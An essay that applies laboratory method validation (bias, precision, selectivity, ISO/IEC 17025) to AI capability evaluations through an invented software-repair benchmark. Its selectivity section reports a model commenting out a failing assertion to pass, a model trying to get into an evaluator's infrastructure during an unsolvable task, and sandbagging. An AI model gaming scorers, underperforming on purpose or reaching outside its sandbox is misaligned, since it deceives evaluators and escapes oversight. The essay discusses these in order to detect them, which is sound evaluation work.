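# Applying laboratory method validation to AI capability evaluations

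## Laboratory method validation and AI capability evaluations

Eurachem, a European network of analytical-chemistry organisations, defines method validation on its *Task Views* page as demonstrating that a measurement procedure suits its intended purpose, by determining the procedure's key performance characteristics and comparing them with requirements. Laboratories that test food, blood, forensic samples or river water routinely validate their methods.

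A capability evaluation scores how well an AI model performs a defined set of tasks, such as answering exam questions or repairing software. Companies and governments use these scores to decide what to buy, release or restrict, so the scores need the same kind of evidence behind them as laboratory results. Laboratories produce this evidence by measuring a short list of properties, each with a known experiment, but AI evaluators have no settled routine for producing it.

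### A test for lead in drinking water

Suppose a water company must keep the lead in its tap water below 10 micrograms per litre and pays a laboratory to check. (The lead figures here are all invented.) A chemist adds acid to a bottle of the tap water to dissolve any lead attached to particles, then feeds a small portion into an instrument and reads the signal. The chemist has already calibrated the instrument by running solutions with known amounts of lead through it and working out how the signal relates to concentration. Using this calibration, the chemist converts the signal to a concentration of 9.4 micrograms per litre.

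The water company cannot tell from that number alone whether to trust it. Dissolved salts may have added to the signal, or the acid may have contained a trace of lead. A second portion from the same bottle might have given 10.6, and another laboratory following the same written instructions might have got 8. Validation is a planned set of experiments to estimate how large each of these effects is before the laboratory starts reporting results to customers.

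*Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (Barwick, 2025) describes how a laboratory validates a method. The laboratory first finishes developing the procedure and writes it down in full, because validation applies only to the final version. A chemist who is still adjusting the amount of acid is still developing the method. The laboratory then writes a plan that gives a target value for each property, the materials to measure, the number and order of measurements, and the statistical analysis. Someone approves the plan before any experiment starts. The laboratory generally checks selectivity very early. In a test for lead, this means checking that only lead produces the signal, since the other results mean little if the instrument is partly measuring salt. After the experiments, the laboratory compares each result with its target and states whether the method is fit for purpose.

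Barwick says the amount of validation a laboratory must do depends on regulatory requirements, the laboratory's experience with similar methods, the range of samples and how critical the decisions based on the results are. The European *Guideline for the validation of physico-chemical analytical methods*, which covers drinking water, requires a method to meet every criterion within one laboratory before trials between laboratories begin.

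### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Clause 7.2.2, as described on the web page *Validation of Methods*, requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed itself, any other non-standard method, and any standard method it has modified or uses outside the intended scope. The validation must be as extensive as the application needs. The laboratory may use one or more of these techniques: measuring reference materials (samples with values established well enough to check a method against), studying the factors that influence the result, varying controlled conditions such as incubator temperature, comparing its results with those of another validated method, taking part in comparisons between laboratories, and evaluating the uncertainty of the result from theory and experience.

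The clause sets no universal pass marks either. The performance figures must be relevant to the customer's needs and consistent with the specified requirements, so a method good enough for screening river water may not be good enough for prosecuting a polluter. If the laboratory later changes the method, it must determine the effect of the change, and validate again if the change affects the original validation. It must also keep records of the whole process.

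A laboratory that follows a published standard method as written only has to verify it. Somebody else has already measured how the method performs, so the laboratory only has to show that it can achieve that performance with its own staff and instruments. If the published spread between repeat measurements is 0.3 micrograms per litre, for example, the laboratory measures one sample ten times and checks whether its own spread is about that size. Eurachem's *The importance of being fit for purpose* (2025) points out that verification takes substantially less work than validating a method developed in-house. But verification only makes sense if published performance figures exist.

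### The six performance characteristics

A performance characteristic is a measured property of a method. Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2025), now in its third edition, is the standard handbook for analytical chemists. Barwick's planning document supplements it and uses the same descriptions. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) is the general reference dictionary for terms in metrology, the science of measurement. The table follows Barwick's wording closely, except for reproducibility, which Barwick treats only as the case where a precision study spans several laboratories.

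| Characteristic | Definition | Usual laboratory experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity | The extent to which the method measures the intended substance without interference from other components that behave similarly | Measure blanks, which contain none of the substance; measure samples with and without a suspected interferent; compare with an independent method |
| Bias | The difference between the mean of a set of results and a reference value | Measure a certified reference material several times; or add a known amount to a sample; or compare with an alternative method |
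| Repeatability | The variability of results from one laboratory, one analyst and the same equipment over a short time | Measure one material repeatedly under unchanged conditions |
| Reproducibility | The variability of results when different laboratories follow the same method | Have several laboratories measure the same material, each more than once |
| Robustness (also ruggedness) | The ability of the method to keep acceptable performance under minor changes in operating conditions | Change conditions such as temperature, time or acidity on purpose and see whether the result moves; one common design covers seven conditions in eight experiments |
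| Working range | The interval over which the method gives results with acceptable uncertainty | Measure a blank and samples of known concentration spaced evenly across the range, at least twice each, in random order |

Chemists use "precision" as the general term for how close repeat results are to one another. Repeatability is precision under the most favourable conditions, intermediate precision is precision within one laboratory when days, analysts or instruments change, and reproducibility is precision across laboratories. A laboratory can estimate repeatability and intermediate precision from one experiment by taking a small group of measurements of the same material on each of several days and comparing the scatter within days with the scatter between days. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) gives the basic method for repeatability and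 reproducibility.

### Bias and precision in numbers

Take a reference material certified to contain 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, and two invented methods that each measure it five times.

- Method A gives 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2.
- Method B gives 8.1, 9.0, 10.4, 10.9 and 11.6.

Bias is the mean of the results minus the reference value. Method A has a mean of 12.0 and a bias of +2.0, while Method B has a mean of 10.0 and an estimated bias of zero. Precision is usually expressed as a standard deviation, which is calculated by squaring each result's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of results, and taking the square root. The standard deviation is about 0.16 for Method A, whose results agree closely with one another but are wrong, and about 1.4 for Method B, whose results are right on average but individually unreliable.

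Repeating a measurement reduces scatter but not bias. The mean of 100 measurements scatters a tenth as much as a single measurement, so Method B's mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Method A's mean would still be 2.0 too high. Because Method A's results agree closely with one another, the laboratory needs an outside reference value to detect the error.

The two faults also lead to different wrong decisions. Suppose the true concentration in a customer's water is 9 micrograms per litre, under the limit of 10. If Method A's bias is the same at that level, it will report about 11 and fail the water every time. Method B will fail the water about one time in four if its errors follow a bell curve.

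Laboratories combine what they learn about both into a measurement uncertainty, the stated spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity measured. Barwick's procedure is to express each source as a standard deviation, take the square root of the sum of the squares, and multiply by a coverage factor, typically 2, for a confidence level of about 95%. Suppose validation of the method behind the 9.4 result found an intermediate precision of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4 in the estimate of its bias. The combined uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and doubling it gives 1.0, so the laboratory should report 9.4 ± 1.0. The water company can then see that its water might be over the limit, which it could not tell from 9.4 alone.

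### How a capability evaluation produces a score

The AI counterpart of the lead test is an invented test of software repair with 100 tasks. Each task consists of a copy of a software project with one known fault and a short written report of that fault, like the ones users file. The model has to change the code to fix the fault.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs software around it, called a harness or sometimes a scaffold. The harness sends the model the fault report and instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running the program, and returns the output. It stops the attempt after a fixed number of steps. Frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot supply much of the common code, so evaluators don't have to write it all themselves.

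The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. A model may fail a task because it misinterpreted a poorly worded instruction, or because the evaluator set the model's reasoning effort low. Much of the advice on this step comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends three separate sets of tasks: a handful for exploration, a larger set for tuning, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until tuning is complete. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, while noting that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. In the software-repair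 test, the 100 tasks are the evaluation set, and the evaluator tunes on other tasks.

The evaluator then gives the model three attempts at each task, 300 in all, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

A scorer marks each attempt right or wrong. Here the scorer is test code that the model never sees, and it checks that the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works. Other evaluations use a person or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that grades answers against written criteria. The network wants evaluators to check an LLM judge's grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

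Last, the evaluator combines the 300 verdicts into one score, which can be done in several ways. Suppose the model solves 45 tasks on all three attempts, 15 on two, 21 on one and 19 on none. The share of successful attempts is 186 out of 300, or 62%. The share of tasks solved on a majority of attempts is 60%, and the share solved at least once is 81%. All three scores summarize the run accurately, but the last is closer to measuring whether the model can do a task at all, and the first to measuring how often it succeeds. The software-repair test will use the first score, the average over all attempts.

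The network formally excludes tests like this one, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It says that many of its practices also apply to these tests, but that they raise further issues, such as the design of the harness and the isolated computer environment in which the model works.

### The two procedures side by side

| Lead in drinking water | Software-repair test |
| --- | --- |
| The water sample | The model: one version, from one provider |
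| The concentration of lead | The ability to repair software faults |
| Sample preparation: adding acid | Elicitation: adjusting prompts, tools and settings |
| The method: written procedure, calibration, instrument and calculation | The method: written procedure, tasks, harness, settings, scorer and analysis |
| The reported concentration | The aggregate score |

Sample preparation and elicitation can both make a result too low or too high. The result is too low if some of the lead stays stuck to particles because no acid was used, or if some of the model's ability doesn't show because there was no elicitation. It is too high if the acid itself contains lead, or if an evaluator tunes prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score. The tuned prompts fit those tasks, so the score rises without any gain in the model's general ability. The network calls this kind of tuning one of the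 most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Chemists catch contaminated acid with a blank, a sample without lead that goes through the whole procedure, including the acid. The evaluator's closest safeguard is the evaluation set that nobody has looked at.

Elicitation should therefore be treated as part of the method. When chemists repeat a measurement to find the smallest amount they can detect, Barwick tells them to repeat the whole procedure, including sample preparation, because preparation also adds scatter. An evaluator who tunes the prompts once and then reruns only the last step will see less scatter than one who starts from scratch each time.

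Treating the model as a sample also raises the question of whether the evaluator is testing the right one. Providers can serve nominally the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in at once) or with its internal numbers stored less precisely to save money. The network warns that such differences can materially change a model's capabilities and may be hard to detect from aggregate results. It recommends recording the model version and the provider, the same kind of record a laboratory keeps for a water sample.

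Many AI evaluators run benchmarks that other people wrote, much as a laboratory adopts a published standard method. The laboratory needs only to verify such a method, which it does by matching known performance figures. A benchmark that comes with tasks and a leaderboard but no measured bias or repeatability gives the evaluator no such figures to match. An evaluator who swaps the harness or writes new prompts has also modified the method, which in a laboratory would be enough to require validation under clause 7.2.2.

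### Who asks for evidence about AI tests

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network reports that Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity in research usually means that a result comes from the thing under study and not from some other cause. This is close to selectivity, but a badly biased scorer would damage it too. The network defines external validity as whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. None of the six characteristics covers this on its own. The closest laboratory equivalent is Barwick's advice to validate on a representative range of sample types and concentrations. Both fields use the term "reproducibility",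 and laboratories express it as a number.

The International Network uses a fourth term, construct validity, for whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure. Its advice touches on most of the six characteristics without using their laboratory names. It advises evaluators to check that a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for its use (working range), consider whether the model saw the questions in training and look for attempts that passed by exploiting loopholes (selectivity), and run several trials per item (repeatability). Robustness is covered least; the closest advice is to record how each change of prompt or setting during elicitation affected the results. The document sets no target values and excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so an evaluator could follow it and still not know whether a score is good enough for the decision at hand.

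A third demand comes from the debate on independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separate whether an evaluator can apply a method properly from whether the method can support the claims people want to make with it, two questions that discussions of evaluators tend to merge. They want a method's credibility to depend on empirical evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits, and not merely on who devised it or how many people use it. Their precedents include forensic science, where reviewers have examined the empirical support for whole techniques, and drug testing, where US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for validation data on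 analytical procedures.

Method A shows why the separation matters. Ten competent laboratories could carry it out correctly and all report about 12.0 for a sample that contains 10.0. A proficiency test, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares their results, would pass all ten if the organiser took their average as the correct value. Similarly, ten careful evaluators could run the software-repair test, whose test code accepts some broken repairs, and agree on an inflated 62%. Their agreement would be evidence that they ran the test consistently, but not that the test code judged the repairs correctly.

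Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among several parties. Research bodies or measurement institutes would carry out validation studies and share the materials. Each verification organisation would provide evidence for the methods it chooses and disclose when no validated method exists for a question. An oversight body would judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

Legislation does not yet require validated methods. California's SB 813, which the state passed in September 2026, lets an organisation earn official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but a documented method can be as biased as Method A. Kalkar and colleagues accept that overseers can ask for little more for now, because the standards and institutions needed to establish evaluators' competence and methods' validity do not exist yet. They propose that designation first depend on what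 an overseer can check today: technical expertise, knowledge of the field and documented quality management. Validated methods would become a requirement as they become available.

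## Stating what is measured and fixing the procedure

Before choosing a method, a laboratory specifies in writing the measurand (the quantity it intends to measure), the scope of the measurements, and the target uncertainty, which is the largest uncertainty the user can accept (Ellison and Williams, 2019, *Metrological Traceability in Chemical Measurement*). Ellison and Williams stress that the measurand must be defined unambiguously. For example, the definition of a liquid's volume should include the temperature, because liquids expand when heated.

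AI evaluators get similar advice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with defining the objective. The vocabulary is less settled than in chemistry, though. In August 2026, NIST asked readers of a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, to comment on the definitions of "validation" and "verification".

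### The decision behind the software-repair test

Suppose a company wants a model to fix a long backlog of minor faults in the public software projects it maintains. Its engineers have worked out that the cost of checking and discarding failed repairs outweighs the savings unless the model succeeds more than 70% of the time. The intended use of the test is therefore to decide whether a given model's success rate exceeds 70%.

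The evaluator builds the 100 tasks from faults that people have already repaired in these projects. The trial run that scored 62% used three attempts per task. The final version uses five, for a total of 500 attempts, and the score is the share that succeed.

The company also has to say how much error it can accept. It would regret adopting a model whose true rate was 60% or rejecting one whose true rate was 80%, so it asks for an uncertainty of no more than ±10 percentage points at about 95% confidence. A score of 83 ± 10 settles the question. With a score of 75 ± 10, the company would have to pay for more tasks or decide on other grounds.

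### These 100 tasks or tasks like them

Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which of two quantities it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those.

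Suppose a model solves the same 73 of 100 tasks on all five runs and fails the other 27 every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 73% on every run, which is above 70%. If the tasks are a random draw from a much larger family of faults, another draw might include a few more or fewer that the model can solve. The 95% interval for its generalised accuracy is roughly 64% to 82%, so the company can't tell whether that accuracy exceeds 70%. Fifty runs per task wouldn't narrow the interval, because all the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test.

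Keller and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The simplest interval, which uses the spread of results across questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

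The company cares about faults that users haven't reported yet, so it needs generalised accuracy, and the evaluator has to describe the family the tasks come from. Here that family is faults in the company's own projects that a user reported, that a person repaired in under a day, and that automated tests can check. The score doesn't apply to large redesigns or to other companies' software. An evaluator who only wants to know whether this month's model beats last month's on a fixed set of questions can use benchmark accuracy and get a more precise answer.

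### Typical performance or best performance

A company that plans to use a model every day wants to know how often the model will succeed under ordinary conditions. A government worried about misuse may want to know the most that a determined user could get out of the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats both aims as legitimate and asks for elicitation for both. To measure the upper bound, an evaluator may have to revise the prompts over successive runs until the model stops refusing or misreading the task. To measure typical performance, the evaluator has to make sure the results match what users would see.

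The two aims also call for different statistics. The network suggests average accuracy for the typical case and worst-case figures for assessing risk. The company's success rate would be closer to the trial run's 62% of successful attempts than to its 81% of tasks solved at least once. Some researchers want more than an average even for everyday use. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton response to NIST's draft guide, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and argues that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

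The upper bound is much harder to determine. It is the highest score over every prompt and tool anyone might try, but an evaluator can try only some of them, so the highest score found is a lower limit on the true maximum.

The software-repair test measures typical performance, but the company would spend some time adjusting its prompt for whichever model it bought, so the evaluator does the same within a fixed allowance.

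### The model alone or the model with its harness

A model needs a harness to repair software, and even a minimal harness limits the number of steps and how much output the model sees. The score therefore depends on both, although people usually quote it as a property of the model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to profile models for particular applications, addresses the same problem in question answering, where a model's ability to base its answers on documents can't be separated from the documents a search component supplies. The paper holds the search component fixed and varies the model.

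Holding the harness fixed allows a fair comparison of models in that harness. It doesn't produce a score for the model alone, since another harness might suit a different model. The company will use the evaluator's harness in its own work, so the measurand can include the harness. The measurand is the expected share of successful attempts by a named model version, in version 1.0 of the harness with stated limits, over the family of faults described above.

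### Quantities that depend on the procedure

Chemists have long worked with quantities of this kind. Ellison and Williams call a measurand "operationally defined", or "empirical", when its definition includes a procedure, and "rational" when it doesn't need one. The total amount of lead in a bottle of water is rational. "Extractable lead" in soil is operationally defined, because the amount extracted depends on which acid the chemist uses, how strong it is and how long it stays in contact with the soil.

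Dietary fibre is the best-known case, where methods differ in what they count as fibre. The Prosky method, an official method of the standards association AOAC, digests the food with a bacterial enzyme at 100 °C. According to Food In Canada, it misses most resistant starch and all the short sugar chains that people can't digest. The later McCleary method uses a pancreatic enzyme at 37 °C, much closer to conditions in the body.

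In the 1990s a European Commission project, described on the EU's research database CORDIS, tackled this with up to 32 laboratories from 15 countries. It prepared five dried foods as reference materials and certified the fibre content of each by five methods, rather than trying to find a single true value. The values below, in grams of fibre per 100 grams, come from the distributor Labmix24's product sheets for *Haricots beans*, *Apple* and *Full fat soya*.

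| Method | Haricot beans | Apple | Full-fat soya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOAC 1990 (Prosky) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| AOAC 1992 | 25.9 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Uppsala | 23.7 | 16.2 | 12.8 |
| Englyst, gas chromatography | 19.8 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Englyst, colorimetry | 20.1 | 13.4 | 12.3 |

Each of the five numbers for beans is correct for its own method. No fixed factor converts one method's results into another's. The 1990 AOAC value is higher than the Englyst gas-chromatography value by 29% for beans, 20% for apple and 6% for soya. If a rule required at least 14 grams, apple would pass by three methods and fail by two.

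### Are capability scores operationally defined?

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. On this view, most capability scores are more like fibre values than total lead, because they depend on how they are measured.

One way to test the claim is to change the procedure and, if the number changes, ask whether either number was wrong. If a chemist measuring total lead leaves out the acid and gets a lower result, that result is wrong, because the bottle contains a definite amount of lead and the method missed some. If an evaluator raises the limit on each repair attempt from 50 steps to 200 and the score goes from 60% to 68%, the 60% is still the correct success rate within 50 steps, and nobody can name a step limit that gives the real one. The same goes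 for the choice between averaging the attempts and counting tasks solved at least once, which the network says affects what the test measures.

There are at least two exceptions. The first is whether a model can do a particular task at all, which doesn't depend on the test. One genuine success shows that it can, whichever harness was used, though a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The second is a quantity that exists outside the test, such as the share of next year's fault reports that the model will resolve once the company has installed it. The company can count these later and may find that the test score was wrong. The network asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the thing of interest directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome. The second exception applies to benchmarks used for prediction.

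So the claim holds for the percentages people usually publish, which are success rates on a set of tasks under particular conditions. How much this matters varies by test. The five fibre methods nearly agree on soya but differ widely on beans, and an evaluator can only find out which case a test resembles by changing the harness and measuring the effect.

An operational definition needn't be arbitrary. The temperature in the McCleary method was chosen for a reason, and an evaluator can likewise choose step limits and tools that match how people will use the model.

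### Comparing scores

If the procedure is part of the definition, a score should be reported with the name of its procedure. For example, the UK recommends an average fibre intake of 30 grams a day for adults, "measured using the AOAC methods", according to *GC and IFST publish Information Statement on dietary fibre*. The company's 70% needs the same kind of label. Its engineers chose that figure by considering repairs made with harness 1.0, so a model that scores 74% in a different harness hasn't passed.

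Two models' scores are comparable when both come from the same procedure. For the same reason, an earlier project summary on CORDIS called for the European Community to adopt a single method of measuring fibre for food labels. The network wants the same scoring criteria and graders for every model but is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators can let prompts differ and still keep the procedure the same by giving every model the same number of tries on the same tuning tasks to find its prompt.

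None of this shows that a score means what its name suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they can height. It argues that before researchers trust several mathematics benchmarks to measure mathematical reasoning, they need to see that the scores converge and that the correlations discriminate between one capability and another. Repeating one test carefully provides neither kind of evidence. The gap is common because benchmark papers tend to target broad abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) classed 321 targets as general capabilities and only 118 as specific applications. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that people who confuse a criterion with its metric can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion.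 Excellent validation figures for the software-repair test would support a claim about minor faults in one company's projects, but not one about "software engineering ability".

### Keeping the tuning tasks apart

Elicitation involves trying different approaches and keeping those that score well, but some score well by luck. Suppose the evaluator writes 20 equally good prompts with a true success rate of 65%, and chance moves each prompt's score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will on average score 5 to 6 points too high, at about 71%. If the evaluator used the final tasks to choose that prompt and reported its score on them, the model would pass the 70% threshold, but it would score only about 65% on fresh tasks.

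This is why the evaluator needs the separate tuning and final sets that the network recommends. The network suggests making the final set 20–30% of the total, so a final set of 100 tasks requires between about 330 and 500 tasks altogether. Here the evaluator collects 400 and randomly assigns 4 to exploration, 296 to tuning and 100 to the final test.

The network's percentages work poorly for small benchmarks. Splitting an existing 100-task benchmark this way leaves 20 to 30 tasks for the final evaluation. With 25 tasks, the uncertainty of generalised accuracy is about twice what it would be with 100, which is too large to meet the company's target of ±10 points. An evaluator with so few tasks could reasonably tune on a smaller share.

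Random allocation is safer than balancing the sets by how hard the tasks look to people. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models.

Whether tasks from one software project may appear in both the tuning and final sets depends on the measurand. A prompt tuned on a project will pick up hints about how that project organises its files. The company's future faults will come from the same projects, so the final score can fairly include the benefit of those hints. If the measurand were repairing software in general, the evaluator would have to put all tasks from a given project in the same set.

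A final set can also become a tuning set by accident. If the evaluator finds a flaw in the harness during the validation experiments, fixes it and reruns the same 100 tasks, those tasks have helped shape the procedure. The evaluator should then draw fresh tasks, so it is a good idea to hold some in reserve.

### What to fix before validation starts

Performance figures apply to only one version of a procedure, so the evaluator fixes that version before measuring performance. For the software-repair test, the evaluator fixes the following.

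| Part of the method | What the evaluator fixes |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | Version 1.0 of the 100 final tasks, including the project copies and the wording of each fault report |
| Harness | Version 1.0, with its tools and the exact code behind it |
| Elicitation | Up to 20 prompts per model, tried on the 296 tuning tasks; the prompt with the highest average goes forward |
| Budgets | 100 steps per attempt, one reasoning-effort setting, five runs per task |
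| Scorer | Version 1.0 of the hidden test code; an attempt that runs out of steps counts as a failure |
| Analysis | The average over all 500 attempts, the formula for the uncertainty, and a rule for attempts that crash because of a server fault |

The analysis is the easiest row to leave until later, but doing so can change the verdict. Of the three scores the trial run could have produced, only 81% is above the company's line. The network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing down the experiments and even a draft of the report, and getting both approved, before they start work with the model.

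For later changes, the network suggests version numbers that separate significant redesigns, minor adjustments and bug fixes. Version numbers help people trace a result, but they don't show whether the old validation still applies. Even a bug fix to the hidden test code will lower scores if the old code accepted broken repairs. The evaluator has to find out how a change affects the results, as a laboratory does under ISO/IEC 17025.

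### Which models the validation covers

In chemistry, the matrix is everything in a sample except the substance being measured. In tap water it is mostly water with some dissolved salts, and in blood it includes proteins and fats. Ellison and Williams note that a complex matrix may influence the apparent value of the substance. *Metrological and quality concepts in analytical chemistry* (2021) defines a constant shift of this kind as an additive matrix effect. For example, salts might add 0.5 micrograms per litre to every lead reading, whatever the lead concentration. A laboratory that has validated a lead method on tap water therefore can't assume that the method works on blood.

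If the model is the sample and its repair ability is the substance being measured, the matrix is everything else about the model that can affect the result, including how it formats commands, how readily it refuses, and how much text it can take in at once. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports that one model abbreviated about 69 large files when the task called for complete ones. This behavior would ruin many correct repairs in a harness that replaces whole files, but might have no effect in one that applies small edits. An evaluator using the first harness could easily mistake the resulting low score for low ability.

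A laboratory that compared the five methods in the fibre table only on soya would wrongly conclude that they were nearly interchangeable. An evaluator who compares two harnesses on only one model could make the same mistake.

The software-repair test therefore needs to be validated on several models. The plan specifies three from different providers, with at least one scoring above 70% on the tuning tasks and at least one below. The resulting scope is narrower than that of a chemist's tap water test, because a validation on this year's models can't cover changes in later ones. Tap water will be much the same next year, but a provider's next model may format its commands differently or reason at far greater length.

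The company will want to test new models anyway, so the evaluator adds an entry check. Before the full test, a new model attempts 50 of the tuning tasks, and someone checks the record of every failed attempt for refusals, formatting errors and commands the harness couldn't carry out. If problems like these cause more than one failure in ten, the model is outside the scope. The evaluator then has to adapt the harness and repeat the affected validation experiments before reporting a score.

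## Selectivity: checking that a pass comes from the capability

Other substances in a sample can add to an instrument's signal or weaken it. Chemists call these substances interferents and test a method's selectivity by checking how much they change its results.

A laboratory can rarely check every possible interferent. OIV's *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (2005), which the International Organisation of Vine and Wine adopted for wine-testing laboratories, recommend choosing those likely on chemical grounds to cause trouble and checking at least the worst cases. For example, a colour test for ammonia will probably also respond to primary aliphatic amines, which are closely related to ammonia.

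### Blanks, added interferents and second methods

Suppose the lead instrument gives 200 counts for each microgram of lead per litre, and the chemist suspects that another metal also produces a signal. A blank with the usual salts but no lead reads 50 counts. The chemist then adds 100 micrograms per litre of the other metal to the same blank, and the reading rises to 150.

The other metal produced 100 counts, or 1 count per microgram, so the method is 200 times more sensitive to lead than to this metal. OIV calls that ratio the selectivity index. Tap water with 100 micrograms of the metal per litre would give a lead result 0.5 micrograms per litre too high. OIV's general principle is that selectivity should be good enough for the laboratory to ignore any interference. The 0.5 error is half the ±1.0 uncertainty of the lead result, so the chemist can't ignore it.

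These two measurements only cover interferents the chemist thought of. To look for others, the laboratory measures real samples by a second method that works on a different physical principle. If the two methods disagree, something is interfering with at least one of them. Even if they agree, an interferent could be affecting both equally.

### What can interfere with a capability score

| Interferent | Effect on score | Example in the software-repair test |
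| --- | --- | --- |
| Training contamination | Raises it | The model saw the published repair during training and recalls it |
| Answers within reach during the test | Raises it | The project copy includes later history that contains the repair |
| Exploiting the scorer | Raises it | The model deletes the check that was failing, and the hidden tests pass |
| Refusals | Lowers it | The model declines to touch password code because the work looks like an attack |
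| Misread instructions | Lowers it | The fault report leaves out a file name that the hidden tests expect |
| Failing tools | Lowers it | A software package is missing, so the model can't run the program |
| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | Lowers it | The model can repair the fault but submits a broken repair |
| Recognising the test | Either | The model works differently from how it would in ordinary use |

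Test code that rejects correct repairs also lowers the score, but the evaluator finds that problem by running the scorer on repairs known to be good.

Whether something counts as interference depends on the measurand. The software-repair test measures typical performance, so refusals to work on password code belong in the score, because the model will probably still refuse after the company buys it. In a test of a model's best performance, the same refusals would be interference. Looking up the published repair is interference for the company, because its future faults won't have published repairs.

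### An agent that does nothing

The evaluator's nearest equivalent of a blank is an agent that receives each task and submits the project without changing any code. It should fail every task, because every fault is still there.

Suppose the do-nothing agent passes 3 of the 100 final tasks. In two of them the hidden tests never run the faulty code, and in the other the fault only appears on computers set to a different time zone. Any model would pass these tasks even without fixing the fault, which adds up to 3 points to its score. The evaluator replaces them with three tasks from the reserve, gives the task set a new version number and repeats the control until the do-nothing agent passes none. This doesn't count as tuning on the final tasks, because no model has attempted them.

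The control takes very few resources to run, but it only catches tasks that can be passed by doing nothing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a case it would miss. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a fault that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line that stops the program if some condition doesn't hold. The model turned the assertion into a comment, so it no longer ran, and submitted that as its repair. To catch this, an evaluator can add a second control, a simple program that only disables the failing check in every task. Any task this program passes needs better hidden tests.

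Both controls are more like pure water than like a chemist's best blanks, which contain everything in the sample except the substance being measured. They have no memory of published repairs and no habits in using tools, so they can't reveal interference that comes from the model itself.

### Tasks with essential information removed

To include the model in the check, the evaluator can remove something from the task that the model needs. In software repair, this should be a detail that appears only in the fault report and that the hidden tests check, such as the exact wording of a new error message. Deleting the whole report is too crude, because a strong model may find the fault by reading the code, which is a real ability.

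Suppose 20 of the tuning tasks have a detail like this. The evaluator deletes the detail from each task and gives a model five attempts at each. The model passes 8 of the 100 attempts, all on the same two tasks. In one task, the log (the record of everything the model wrote and did) shows that the model found the wording in the project's manual, which it could fairly use. In the other, the model wrote the exact sentence without having read it during the attempt, most likely because it saw the repair in training.

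A pass in this experiment shows that the information came from somewhere else, but not where, so the evaluator also needs the log. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model may recall a repair only when prompted with the report's original wording, which the evaluator has removed.

Unsolvable tasks can also show what a model will try when it has no honest way to pass. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model an unsolvable task by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Evaluators should therefore run this control only in an environment with no access to outside systems.

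### Fresh tasks and unpublished tasks

The software-repair test is exposed to training contamination, because a model may have seen the published repairs.

The direct check for contamination is to compare the model's score on the 100 final tasks with its score on new ones. Suppose the evaluator collects 50 faults that people repaired after the model's training data ended, and the model scores 74% on the old tasks and 66% on the new ones. This 8-point gap could easily be chance, because its 95% uncertainty is about ±16 points, assuming the model always solves or always fails any given task. A sample of 50 new tasks can therefore reveal only a large effect.

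Even a clear gap could arise because the new faults are harder. One way to check is to run an older model whose training ended before anyone repaired any of the 150 faults, so it can't have seen either set. If it shows the same gap, the new faults are harder. This works only if the older model can solve a fair number of the tasks.

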